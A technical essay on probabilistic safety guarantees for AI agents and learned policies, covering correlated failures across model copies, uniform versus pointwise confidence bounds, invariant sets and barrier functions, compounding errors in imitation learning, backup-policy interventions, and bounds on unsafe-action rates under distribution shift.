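Suppose 10,000 servers each run a copy of an agent on the same nightly clean-up job. The contexts are identical, and each copy has a 0.0001 chance of deleting the wrong folder. Language models that sample their output use a pseudo-random generator, which computes its numbers from a starting value called a seed. The copies fail independently if each has its own seed, but they all make the same choice if they share one.

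| On one night | Separate seeds | One shared seed |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of wrong deletions | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one | 63% | 0.01% |
| Chance of ten or more | about 1 in 9 million | 0.01% |
| Chance of all 10,000 | $10^{-40{,}000}$ | 0.01% |

With a new shared seed each night, the company would have a failure about once every 27 years on average, but each failure would lose the folder on every server at once. If the servers hold backups of each other's data, this would be much worse than one loss a night.

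Weak correlation matters too. If each pair of copies has correlation $\rho$, the variance of the number of failures among $n$ copies is

$$n\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,[1 + (n-1)\rho].$$

For 10,000 copies with one expected failure in total, a correlation of 0.01 between failures leaves the expected number at one but makes the standard deviation ten times as large as it would be if failures were independent.

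Copies also share their weights, and separate seeds don't protect against a flaw in the weights. Suppose a developer believes there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that training produced a model that wipes any folder called `archive`. If 10,000 copies each encounter such a folder, the expected number of wiped folders is one, but the actual number will be either 0 or 10,000. This probability of 0.0001 measures the developer's uncertainty, not $u(s)$, which is either 0 or 1 in those states for the trained model. A proof that $u(s) \le 0.0001$ everywhere would therefore rule out the flaw.

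When copies draw their actions separately, such a proof also protects against events that affect all of them at once. If an attacker showed the same malicious web page to 10,000 agents, the chance of ten or more unsafe actions in their next 10,000 steps would still be at most 1 in 9 million. An average rate doesn't give this protection. If a company-wide migration left a user's database edits in every folder, 10,000 copies of the file agent taking one step each would take about 8,000 unsafe actions instead of about two.

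### Confidence in each state and in all states at once

When a developer estimates a bound from data, the data may be misleading. Suppose a test produces bounds for 1,000 states, and every data sample leads to wrong bounds for ten of them, a different ten each time. For any state chosen in advance, the bound is right with 99% confidence. But because every sample produces some wrong bounds, the confidence that all 1,000 hold is zero. A run through 100 of these states, picked at random, has a 65% chance of reaching at least one with a wrong bound, where $u(s)$ could be anything up to 1.

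The 99% here is *state-pointwise* confidence, which applies to each fixed state separately. The chain-rule proof uses the bound in every state the agent might reach, so it requires *state-uniform* confidence, which is the probability that the bounds hold in all states at once.

Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, prove guarantees of both kinds. PAC, or "probably approximately correct", means that with high confidence over the data, the chance of failure is small. They study systems with known equations of motion and random disturbances, such as gusts of wind, whose distribution is unknown. From a sample of disturbances, they compute a region of safe states that no sampled disturbance would push the system out of. Under the pointwise guarantee, for each fixed state in the region, with confidence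 $1-\alpha$, the system stays inside for one step with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. Under the uniform guarantee, with confidence $1-\alpha$, this bound holds for every state in the region at once, which gives a probability of at least $(1-\varepsilon)^k$ of staying inside for $k$ steps. They note that the pointwise result does not directly extend to several steps, and argue that some earlier papers needed further justification for moving from pointwise to uniform bounds.

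Pointwise confidence still gives a weaker guarantee if the states in a run don't depend on the sample. By the union bound, the probability that a $k$-step run reaches a state with a wrong bound is at most $k\alpha$, taken over the randomness of both the sample and the run. This guarantee fails if an attacker searches for states with wrong bounds, or if training on the same data steers the policy towards states that only looked safe.

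Uniform confidence can take fewer samples than pointwise confidence. Wu and colleagues get the uniform kind by restricting the function that defines the region to one that is linear in its parameters. With 15 parameters, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 99.9% confidence, their formulas give about 4,400 samples for the uniform guarantee and 66,000 for the more general pointwise one. Raising the confidence of the uniform guarantee to 99.9999% would take about 1,400 more samples.

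Long runs are difficult because they need a small $\varepsilon$, and the required sample size grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. In one example, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ guarantees a 95% chance of staying in the region for five steps, but only 37% for 100 steps. A 99% chance over 1,000 steps would require about 4.4 million samples. For a model of a jet engine, the method found no region to certify, even with $\varepsilon$ as high as 0.99. The guarantees cover any starting state in the region, but they assume that future disturbances come from the same distribution as the sample, so they don't cover changes in that distribution, such as those caused by a change in the weather.

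A similar problem arises when a developer chooses between policies. If 1,000 unsafe policies each have a 5% chance of passing a safety test, about 50 will pass, and the developer may deploy one of them. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) avoids this by estimating the environment's transitions once, with a margin of error for each state and action. It then works backwards from the end of a run to bound each policy's chance of exceeding a cost limit. If the transition estimates are within their margins, the bounds hold for all policies in the class, including one the developer picks after seeing the data.

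The same problem arises at every training update. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* bounds how far a policy can violate its constraint across $K$ updates with confidence $1 - K\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the failure probability of each update. For 95% confidence over 1,000 updates, $\alpha$ must be 0.00005. This is feasible because the number of runs needed per update grows only with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$.

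### From an average to a run-level guarantee

A sufficiently strict limit on an average can also guarantee safe runs, but only for the start and environment that produced the average. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, call a run safe if the agent stays in a set of safe states from time 0 to time $T$. They show that the chance of a safe run is at least $1-\delta$ if the probability of being in the safe set, averaged over those $T+1$ time points, is at least

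$$1 - \frac{\delta}{T+1}.$$

The proof uses the union bound. If the average probability of being outside the set is at most $\delta/(T+1)$, the probabilities at the $T+1$ time points add up to at most $\delta$, so the chance of ever being outside the set is at most $\delta$. For this argument to guarantee a 99% chance of a safe run over 10,000 time points, the average probability of being inside the set must be at least 99.9999%. Similarly, if the average rate of unsafe actions is at most $\delta/T$, the chance of any unsafe action during the run is at most $\delta$.

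Discounting makes the condition much harder to meet, because late steps have so little weight that a policy could fail often in them and still have a tiny discounted failure rate. Paternain and colleagues show that the discounted share of time outside the safe set must be at most $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k\delta$ to guarantee safety up to time $k$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 1\%$, this limit is about 0.00004 for $k = 100$ and 0.000000004 for $k = 1{,}000$. The undiscounted condition allows 0.00001 for $k = 1{,}000$, over 2,000 times as much.

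In *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) point out that the undiscounted condition is sufficient but not necessary. If 1% of runs are unsafe throughout and the rest are clean, as in the earlier example of a misread request, the chance of a safe run and the average are both 99%. The policy meets a run-level requirement of 99% but fails the condition by a factor of 10,000 over 10,000 time points. A developer who imposes the condition may therefore reject policies that do more useful work. Chen and colleagues show that this lowers the best achievable reward by at most about $\lambda\delta$, where $\lambda$ measures how much reward the developer could gain by relaxing the average limit slightly. The loss is small if safety is easy to achieve, but can be large if the limit rules out valuable behaviour.

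The database-deleting agent could meet the condition in a quiet folder where it finds such edits at one step in 100,000, so at most 1% of its 1,000-step runs would contain an unsafe action. In a busier folder, where each step has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of involving such edits, 63% of runs would contain one. An agent with a uniform bound of 1 in 100,000 per step would stay below 1% in both folders.

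## Do safe actions keep the system out of harmful states?

A policy can take only permitted actions and still cause a disaster if the specification covers only each action's immediate effect. Suppose a car is heading for a wall, and its policy chooses an acceleration once a second, anywhere from −5 metres per second squared (full braking) to +5 (full throttle). The specification forbids any choice that makes the car hit the wall within that second, but permits full braking if every choice would. The policy uses full throttle unless that would make the car hit the wall within the second, in which case it brakes fully. It never takes an unsafe action, so $u(s) = 0$ in every state, but a car that starts 100 metres from the wall at 10 metres per second always crashes.

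| Time | Distance to wall | Speed | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 100 m | 10 m/s | 10 m |
| 1 s | 87.5 m | 15 m/s | 22.5 m |
| 2 s | 70 m | 20 m/s | 40 m |
| 3 s | 47.5 m | 25 m/s | 62.5 m |
| 4 s | 20 m | 30 m/s | 90 m |

The car brakes at four seconds and hits the wall at about 26 metres per second (95 km/h). It needed to brake by two seconds to avoid the crash, but the specification permitted full throttle at that point because the car would still be 47.5 metres from the wall a second later.

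A file agent can make the same kind of mistake. It might move the only copy of a report into a temporary folder and then restart the machine, which empties that folder. A rule against deleting files would allow both commands.

### Invariant sets

The remedy is to define an action as unsafe if it makes a harmful state unavoidable. An *invariant set* $K$ is a set of harmless states such that, from each of them, at least one action is certain to keep the system in $K$. A system that starts in $K$ can therefore stay there forever.

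For the car, let $x$ be the distance to the wall and $v$ the speed. Stopping takes $v^2/10$ metres, so the natural candidate for $K$ is the set of states with $v^2/10 \le x$. One second of full braking reduces the speed to $v' = v - 5$ and the distance to $x' = x - v + 2.5$. Then

$$\frac{v'^2}{10} = \frac{v^2}{10} - v + 2.5 \le x - v + 2.5 = x',$$

so the car is still in $K$. (Below 5 metres per second, it stops within the second and before the wall.)

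The new specification forbids any action that might take the car out of $K$. Full throttle is still safe at zero and one second. At two seconds it is unsafe, but the car can hold its speed or brake instead. If $u(s) \le \varepsilon$ in every state of $K$ under this specification, then by the run-level bound, the chance that the car leaves $K$ within $T$ steps is at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^T$. All the harmful states lie outside $K$, so this also bounds the chance of a crash.

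When the states are few enough to list, a program can find the largest invariant set by elimination. It starts with all harmless states, removes those from which no action is certain to stay in the remaining set, and repeats until nothing changes. Each pass accounts for one more step into the future. For the car, the first pass removes the state with 7.5 metres left at 15 metres per second, since the car travels 12.5 metres in the next second even under full braking. The second pass removes the state with 25 metres left at 20 metres per second, from which full braking leads to the state just removed. The third removes the state with 47.5 metres left at 25 metres per second, which the car reached after three seconds.

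A language model has too many contexts for this procedure, so a developer would need a rule that describes the set, as $v^2/10 \le x$ does for the car. For the file agent, the rule might be that every file the user needs has a copy in a folder that nothing empties automatically.

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, point out that many control-theoretic methods make the strong assumption that if an action keeps the next state safe, safe actions will remain available in all later states. This is true when "safe" means inside an invariant set, but false when it means only that the car has not yet hit the wall.

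### Barrier functions for random systems

In a random environment, there may be no action that is certain to keep the system inside a useful set. A *barrier function* $B$ extends the idea by giving each state a danger score between 0 and 1, with a score of 1 for every harmful state. Suppose that under any permitted action, the expected score rises by at most $c$ per step:

$$\mathbb{E}[B(s') \mid s, a] \le B(s) + c.$$

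If each run is frozen as soon as it reaches a harmful state, the expected score after $T$ steps is at most $B(s_0) + cT$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. Every run that has reached harm has a score of 1 and no run has a score below 0, so the probability of reaching harm within $T$ steps has the same upper bound.

The policy may also take an unsafe action, with probability at most $\varepsilon$ in each state. The worst such an action can do is raise the score to 1, which adds at most $\varepsilon$ to the expected score per step. Therefore

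$$\Pr(\text{harm within } T \text{ steps}) \le B(s_0) + (c + \varepsilon)\,T.$$

The invariant set is the special case where $B$ is 0 inside $K$ and 1 outside, with $c = 0$.

For example, suppose the file agent keeps copies of a file on two disks, each of which fails on any given night with probability 0.001. If one copy is lost, the agent starts making a replacement, which is ready after the following night. The score is 0 with two copies, 0.001 with one and 1 with none. From two copies, the chance of dropping to one is about 0.002 and the chance of losing both is 0.000001, so the expected score rises by about 0.000003. From one copy, with a replacement under way, the expected score after the night is 0.001, the same as before. The condition therefore holds with $c \approx 0.000003$, and the chance of losing the file over 1,000 nights is at most about 0.3%. If the agent also takes an unsafe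 action with probability 0.000001 a night, the bound rises to 0.4%.

Now suppose the agent deletes one copy to save space and never replaces it. The deletion destroys no information, so a specification that covers only immediate loss would permit it. But the chance of losing the file within 1,000 nights is now 63%. The barrier condition forbids the deletion because it raises the expected score after the next night to about 0.002, while the permitted rise is only 0.000003.

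The number $c$ depends on the environment, unlike a bound on $u(s)$. If both disks share a power supply that has a 0.0001 chance per night of destroying them together, $c$ rises to about 0.0001 and the bound for 1,000 nights rises to about 10%. So a uniform bound on unsafe actions limits harm only in environments where the barrier condition holds.

### Compounding errors in imitation learning

Many policies learn from an expert rather than from a specification. In *imitation learning*, a developer records the actions an expert takes in each state and trains a policy to reproduce them. The simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, treats this as ordinary supervised learning. The resulting policy does well on average over the expert's states, but a mistake can take it into states the expert never visited.

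*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a self-driving car that learns when to brake at a yellow light. In the demonstrations, a driver who is braking at one moment is nearly always braking at the next, so the car learns to repeat its previous action. This rule predicts the recorded actions very well, but on the road, once the car brakes by mistake, it keeps braking.

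*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that such errors can grow with the square of the run length. Let each step have a cost between 0 and 1, and let $\varepsilon$ be the learner's average rate of disagreement with the expert over the steps of the *expert's* runs. The learner's expected total cost over $T$ steps exceeds the expert's by at most $T^2\varepsilon$.

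To see why, imagine the learner and the expert starting in the same state and facing the same random events. They stay together until the learner first picks a different action. The chance that this happens at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$, the disagreement rate at step $t$ of the expert's runs. From then on, the learner may pay the full cost of 1 at each of the remaining $T - t + 1$ steps, so the extra cost is at most

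$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T - t + 1) \le T \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t = T^2 \varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the training error suggests 0.1 mistakes per run, but the bound allows an extra cost of 10.

Some problems do show quadratic growth. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence one item at a time. It has an error rate of $\varepsilon$ when its input is the correct previous item. When its input is its own previous prediction, the expected number of mistakes is

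$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1 - (1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this is about 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps and 284 in 1,000, so a run ten times as long has about 60 times as many mistakes.

Too little data leads to the same kind of growth. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, consider a learner with $N$ demonstrations in an environment with $|S|$ states. In the worst case, the learner has a chance of about $|S|/N$ at each step of reaching a state where it never saw the expert act. If it cannot recover from a wrong guess, the chance that it has gone wrong by step $t$ is about $|S|t/N$. Summing this over a run of $H$ steps gives an expected loss of order $|S|H^2/N$.

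If the learner knows the environment's transition probabilities, it can plan a way back to familiar states. Rajaraman and colleagues compare this to a driver who has left the road and needs to know how the car moves to steer back. They prove that the slowest achievable growth in error is then $H^{3/2}$, where $H$ is the number of steps. For 100 steps, that is a factor of 1,000 instead of 10,000.

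### DAgger and the cost of recovery

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to train the learner on the states that its own actions lead to. The first policy learns from the expert's runs. The developer then runs that policy, asks the expert for the right action in each state it visited, and adds the answers to the data. The next policy learns from all the data so far, and the cycle repeats. In the yellow-light example, the data would soon include states in which the car had braked by mistake, along with the expert's instruction to release the brake.

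DAgger therefore measures the disagreement rate $\varepsilon$ under the learner's occupancy measure instead of the expert's. Let $u_{\max}$ be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. (The paper calls this number $u$; it is unrelated to $u(s)$.) The extra cost of the learner is then at most

$$u_{\max}\,T\,\varepsilon.$$

The proof compares the learner's run with the expert's through a chain of intermediate runs, in which the learner acts for the first $t$ steps and the expert acts for the rest. Moving the handover by one step changes the cost only if the two disagree at that step, and then by at most $u_{\max}$. There are $T$ such changes, and the learner disagrees with the expert at an average rate of $\varepsilon$.

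If a good driver can always correct a swerve within three steps, $u_{\max}$ is about 3, and with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ the extra cost over 100 steps is at most 0.3. On a cliff road, one wrong turn can ruin the whole run, so $u_{\max}$ is of order $T$ and the bound is quadratic again. Rajaraman and colleagues report that no algorithm can beat $|S|H^2/N$ in the worst case, even if it can question the expert during training. This does not contradict DAgger, because in that worst case the learner cannot recover from a mistake.

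DAgger guarantees that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $T$, at least one policy has an error of at most $\varepsilon_N + O(1/T)$ on the states it visits. Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy on the states collected in all $N$ rounds. The theorem assumes a strongly convex loss and unlimited data in each round. With a fixed number of runs per round, the number of rounds needed grows with $T^2$. But $\varepsilon$ is still an average for one start and one environment.

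### What a uniform bound does not repair

If the probability of a mistake is at most $\varepsilon$ in every state, the expected number of mistakes in $T$ steps is at most $\varepsilon T$, whatever states the learner reaches after earlier mistakes. Kääriäinen's predictor has no such bound, because it is almost certain to be wrong at the step after a mistake.

The bound does not limit what each mistake costs. Suppose a mistake ruins the rest of the run, so that every step from then on costs 1. The chance of a mistake by step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon t$, so the expected cost is at most

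$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon t = \frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, this is 5.05, even though the expected number of mistakes is at most 0.1. If the risk is exactly 0.001 in every state, the expected cost is 4.89, slightly lower because further mistakes in a run add nothing after the first. With the same risk over 1,000 steps, the expected cost is 368.

If each mistake instead costs at most $k$ in total, the expected cost is at most $k\varepsilon T$. With $k = 3$, the bound is 0.3 for 100 steps and 3 for 1,000. For a file agent, keeping snapshots that can undo any command would lower $k$ without changing $u(s)$. An agent that can also delete the snapshots benefits much less, because one of its mistakes may be permanent.

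### Three regimes of covariate shift

The quadratic bound describes the worst case, and behaviour cloning often works well. Spencer and colleagues explain the difference by whether the learner can represent the expert's policy and whether the expert visits every state that the learner will. They measure the second condition with a density ratio, which is how many times more likely a state is in the learner's runs than in the expert's. Statisticians call such a change in the inputs "covariate shift".

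| Regime | Learner can represent the expert's policy | Largest density ratio | Bound on extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | yes | any | approaches 0 with enough data |
| Goldilocks | no | at most $C$ | $\min(TCu_{\max}\varepsilon,\; T^2\varepsilon)$ with cloning |
| Hard | no | infinite | order $T^2\varepsilon$ unless the expert answers questions |

A learner may be unable to copy the expert because it sees less. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, a 2025 paper, gives the example of robots whose senses or bodies differ from a human demonstrator's. It argues that if some mistakes are inevitable, the learner has to interact with the environment to discover which ones have serious consequences.

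In the Goldilocks regime, a modest density ratio limits cloning's errors. If $C = 5$, $u_{\max} = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the extra cost is at most 0.5, compared with 10 from the quadratic bound. Spencer and colleagues also propose ALICE, a family of methods that uses a simulator to find which states the learner visits. One version gives more weight to demonstrations from those states, which removes the factor $C$. If the estimated density ratios are off by $\gamma_r$ on average, the bound becomes $Tu_{\max}(\varepsilon + \gamma_r)$. However, $\varepsilon$ is now the error after reweighting, which may be harder to make small if the learner cannot copy the expert.

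The regimes also bear on a dispute about why failures like the yellow-light car's happen. Other researchers had blamed causal confusion, in which the learner mistakes an effect of braking for a reason to brake. Spencer and colleagues reply that the learner in those experiments observes all the relevant variables, so cloning would recover the expert's behaviour if it had unlimited data from every kind of state and a flexible enough policy. They attribute the failures to limited data or a limited model, and say that covariate shift then makes them worse.

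Standard benchmarks provide little evidence about the harder regimes. Spencer and colleagues cloned experts on seven common control tasks, with 25 demonstrations each, and the clones scored close to the experts on nearly all of them. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the clone scored 4,605 and the expert 4,487. The largest relative gap was on Ant, a four-legged robot, where the clone scored 3,353 and the expert 4,186, with wide variation between runs. Spencer and colleagues conclude that these tasks belong to the easy regime and can't show how errors compound in real driving.

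### Continuous actions

The bounds so far count each action as right or wrong, which suits a choice between braking and accelerating but not a choice of steering angle. A learner that sees a finite number of demonstrations will almost never match a continuous action exactly, so $\varepsilon$ is close to 1 and the bound $T^2\varepsilon$ is useless. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) make this precise with a function on the interval from 0 to 1. A learner can estimate the function to within about $1/n$ from $n$ exact samples, but in the worst case its estimate still differs from the true value with probability 1.

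They therefore measure how far the learner's actions are from the expert's, and they find that small distances can compound exponentially. Their main theorem constructs a family of control problems in which a learner can make its average error on the expert's states as small as $\varepsilon_n$, up to a constant. When it acts for $H$ steps, however, its expected extra cost on at least one problem in the family is at least a constant times

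$$1.05^H\,\varepsilon_n,$$

up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

In these problems, the expert and the environment are smooth and deterministic, and the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, with or without the expert's control. The problems are still difficult because the learner does not know the environment's dynamics. The proof uses two possible environments, each with its own expert, and the learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which one it is in. Each expert's policy would destabilise the other environment. Doing nothing would be stable in both, but it would not match the demonstrations.

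The theorem covers every way of learning from demonstrations alone, including methods that know the cost function, provided that the resulting policy is "simple". A simple policy is smooth and bases each action only on the current state, and any random noise it adds does not depend on the state. The proof's construction may not work for policies that break one of these conditions. In a simulation of a hard case, errors grew quickly under behaviour cloning and more slowly under a diffusion policy, which can produce several different actions in the same state. Committing to four or eight actions at a time, known as action chunking, reduced the errors further. All of these policies still ended up with larger errors than random inputs or no input.

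Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that cloning works if the expert stabilises the system and the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out. But if the environment itself may be unstable, no method that learns only from demonstrations can avoid exponentially growing error in the worst case.

A bound in every state would prevent the exponential growth. Suppose the learner's action is within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's in *every* state. Its run is then the expert's run with a disturbance of at most $\varepsilon$ at each step. In the paper's definition of stability, a disturbance has an effect of at most $C\rho^j$ times its size after $j$ further steps, where $\rho$ is below 1. Adding up the effects of all past disturbances shows that the learner is never further from the expert's path than

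$$\sum_{j=0}^{\infty} C\rho^j\,\varepsilon = \frac{C\varepsilon}{1-\rho}.$$

With $C = 2$ and $\rho = 0.9$, this is $20\varepsilon$ for a run of any length. The exponential growth is possible because the learner's error is small only on the expert's states.

Language models choose from a finite list of tokens, so this theorem doesn't apply to their text. Simchowitz and colleagues note that errors in this setting compound at most polynomially. They cite a 2024 finding by Foster and colleagues that training with log-loss, the usual objective for text, can remove the error's dependence on run length in some settings.

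### Backup policies

Recovery is easier when a second policy can take over. Wagener and colleagues use one in SAILR, a method that keeps a reinforcement learner safe while it explores. The developer supplies this backup policy $\mu$, which may be bad at the task but rarely fails from the usual starting states. SAILR also needs an estimate $\bar Q(s,a)$ of the chance of eventually failing if the system takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\mu$, with later failures discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step.

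When the learner proposes an action, SAILR compares its estimated risk with that of the backup policy. If

$$\bar Q(s,a) - \bar Q(s,\mu) > \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is a small threshold, the backup policy acts instead. Take the car heading for the wall, with full braking as the backup policy. At one second, full throttle is acceptable, because braking would still work afterwards. At two seconds it would make a crash unavoidable, so SAILR brakes. The rule looks at added risk because the system may sometimes reach states where the backup policy can't help. Wagener and colleagues argue that a rule based on total risk could be too conservative there.

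Their safety theorem says that for *any* learner, the discounted chance of failure with interventions is at most

$$\bar Q(d_0,\mu) + \frac{\min(\sigma + \eta,\, 2\gamma)}{1-\gamma},$$

where $d_0$ is the distribution of starting states and $\sigma$ allows for errors in the risk estimate. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a backup risk of 0.001 and $\sigma + \eta = 0.0001$, the limit is 1.1%. With $\sigma + \eta = 0.01$, it exceeds 100%. The small risk that each intervention check lets through adds up over the run, much as $c$ does in the barrier bound.

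The theorem assumes that the developer knows which states are unsafe and that the system can never leave them. It also assumes that in every safe state and for every action,

$$\bar Q(s,a) + \sigma \ge c(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\bar Q(s',\mu)],$$

where $c(s,a)$ is 1 when a failure occurs and 0 otherwise. This has the same form as the barrier condition: today's risk score, plus some slack, has to cover the expected score tomorrow. The backup policy only has to be safe from the starting distribution, but the inequality has to hold everywhere. If a developer replaces an exact estimate with one that is off by up to 0.0001 in each state and action, $\sigma$ grows by about 0.0002 and the bound by about two percentage points. An estimate that is accurate only on average gives no such limit.

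SAILR also trains the learner to act without needing interventions. During training, each intervention ends the learner's run with a penalty of −1, so the best policy for this modified task never triggers one. If the learner comes within $\varepsilon'$ of the best achievable reward on that task, its chance of failure without the backup policy exceeds the bound above by at most $\varepsilon'$. However, the learner may avoid valuable states because the rule blocks access to them. If the best policy for the original task would trigger an intervention with probability 0.001, the learner loses at most 0.2 plus $\varepsilon'$ in reward, out of a possible total of 100.

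In simulated robot tasks, SAILR had a small fraction of the unsafe training runs of standard methods. But its guarantee for the unassisted learner is an average over the same starting states and transitions as in training. A car that can brake at only 1 metre per second squared on ice needs 200 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, so both the learner and the full-braking backup could fail in states where they were safe on a dry road.

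## How far can the rate rise when the states or the policy change only a little?

Suppose a developer cannot prove a uniform bound and knows only the average unsafe-action rate $R$ on a test distribution $d$. If the deployment distribution $d'$ resembles $d$, the deployment rate should be close to $R$. How close depends on how resemblance is measured, and for rare failures the common measures lead to very different bounds. The bounds below assume that $R$ is known exactly and that each $u(s)$ stays fixed. The second assumption excludes cases where hidden facts change while the contexts stay the same.

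### A limit on the density ratio

If no state is more than $C$ times as likely under $d'$ as under $d$, then

$$R(d') = \sum_s d'(s)\,u(s) \le C \sum_s d(s)\,u(s) = CR.$$

With $C = 10$, a rate of 0.0001 can rise to at most 0.001.

The exact worst case comes from an adversary who chooses $d'$ and may give each state up to $C$ times its old weight. The adversary gives the full $C\,d(s)$ to the state where $u(s)$ is highest, then works down the ranking until the weights add up to one. The states used make up a share $1/C$ of the test distribution, so the highest possible rate is the average of $u(s)$ over the worst $1/C$ of that distribution. In finance, this quantity is called the *conditional value at risk*, such as the average loss in the worst 10% of cases.

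For the file agent in a quiet folder, the worst 0.02% of states involve database edits and the next 0.08% involve edits to source code.

| Largest density ratio $C$ | Share of states averaged | Highest possible rate | $CR$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.00021 | 0.00021 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.0020 | 0.0021 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.020 | 0.021 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.2 | 0.21 |
| 5,000 | 0.02% | 0.8 | over 1 |

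As $C$ grows, the conditional value at risk rises from the average to the highest $u(s)$ of any state in the test distribution. The busy shared folder, where 10% of states are of the rare kind, is exactly the worst case for $C = 100$.

Density ratios are hard to measure when contexts never repeat. A developer can compare the shares of broad categories, but this understates $C$. For example, suppose rare states are as common in use as in the test, but database edits rise from 20% to 80% of those rare states. The ratio is then 1 for rare states as a whole and 4 for database edits. A single context that can occur in use but not in the test makes $C$ infinite.

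### Total variation, divergence and distance

*Total variation distance* allows for new states. It is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, $\delta = \frac{1}{2}\sum_s |d'(s) - d(s)|$. Since $u(s)$ lies between 0 and 1,

$$R(d') - R(d) = \sum_s [d'(s) - d(s)]\,u(s) \le \sum_{s:\,d'(s) > d(s)} [d'(s) - d(s)] = \delta.$$

The new rate is at most $R + \delta$, because the agent might act unsafely every time in the new states. If $R = 0.0001$ and 1% of states are new ($\delta = 0.01$), the limit is 0.0101, about a hundred times the old rate. If the developer also has a uniform bound $\varepsilon$, the limit falls to $R + \delta\varepsilon$.

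The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, $D(d' \| d) = \sum_s d'(s) \ln[d'(s)/d(s)]$, averages the logarithm of the density ratio and is measured in nats. Pinsker's inequality gives $\delta \le \sqrt{D/2}$, so a divergence of 0.1 nats limits both $\delta$ and the rate to about 0.22.

That bound ignores how small $R$ is. A sharper one comes from merging all states and actions into two outcomes, unsafe and safe. For two probabilities $q$ and $p$, the binary divergence is

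$$\mathrm{kl}(q \| p) = q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

The log-sum inequality states that $\sum_i a_i \ln(a_i/b_i) \ge a \ln(a/b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the totals of the non-negative numbers $a_i$ and $b_i$. Applying it to $d'(s)\,u(s)$ and $d(s)\,u(s)$, then to $d'(s)[1-u(s)]$ and $d(s)[1-u(s)]$, and adding the results gives

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(R(d') \,\|\, R(d)\big) \le D(d' \| d).$$

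For $R = 0.0001$ and $D = 0.1$, the largest rate that satisfies this is about 0.023, a tenth of Pinsker's figure. (The order of the distributions matters: a limit of 0.1 on $D(d \| d')$ would allow a rate of up to 0.096.)

A deterministic policy that is unsafe in 0.01% of states can reach an unsafe rate of 2.3% when the state distribution shifts by a divergence of only 0.1 nats. The shift makes the unsafe states about 225 times as common and all others slightly less common. The divergence stays small because it grows with the logarithm of the ratio, so a small divergence is weak evidence that rare failures will stay rare.

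More generally, the worst distribution under a KL limit multiplies each $d(s)$ by a factor that grows exponentially with $u(s)$. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) applies the same idea to training. An attacker controls the surrounding traffic in a driving simulator but must stay within a KL limit of realistic traffic. The theoretically optimal attacker multiplies the realistic probability of each traffic pattern by $\exp(-J/\tau)$, where $J$ is the total reward the driving policy would earn and $\tau$ is a constant. Training alternates between an approximation of this attacker and the driving policy, because the policy's weak points change as it improves.

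The *chi-squared divergence*, $\chi^2(d' \| d) = \sum_s [d'(s)-d(s)]^2/d(s)$, penalises large density ratios much more heavily. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of $u(s)$ under $d$. Because the differences $d'(s) - d(s)$ add up to zero, subtracting $R$ from every $u(s)$ changes nothing, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$R(d') - R = \sum_s [d'(s) - d(s)]\,[u(s) - R] \le \sigma\sqrt{\chi^2} \le \sqrt{R(1-R)\,\chi^2}.$$

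With $R = 0.0001$ and a chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ of at most 0.1, the new rate is at most 0.0033. This limit on the divergence excludes the 225-fold shift, which has a divergence of about 5.

Unlike these measures, the *Wasserstein distance* $W$ depends on how similar the new states are to the old ones. It is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn $d$ into $d'$. If $u$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the new rate is at most $R + LW$. For example, if $L = 0.01$ per metre and a robot's positions shift by 10 centimetres on average, the rate rises by at most 0.001, even if every position is new.

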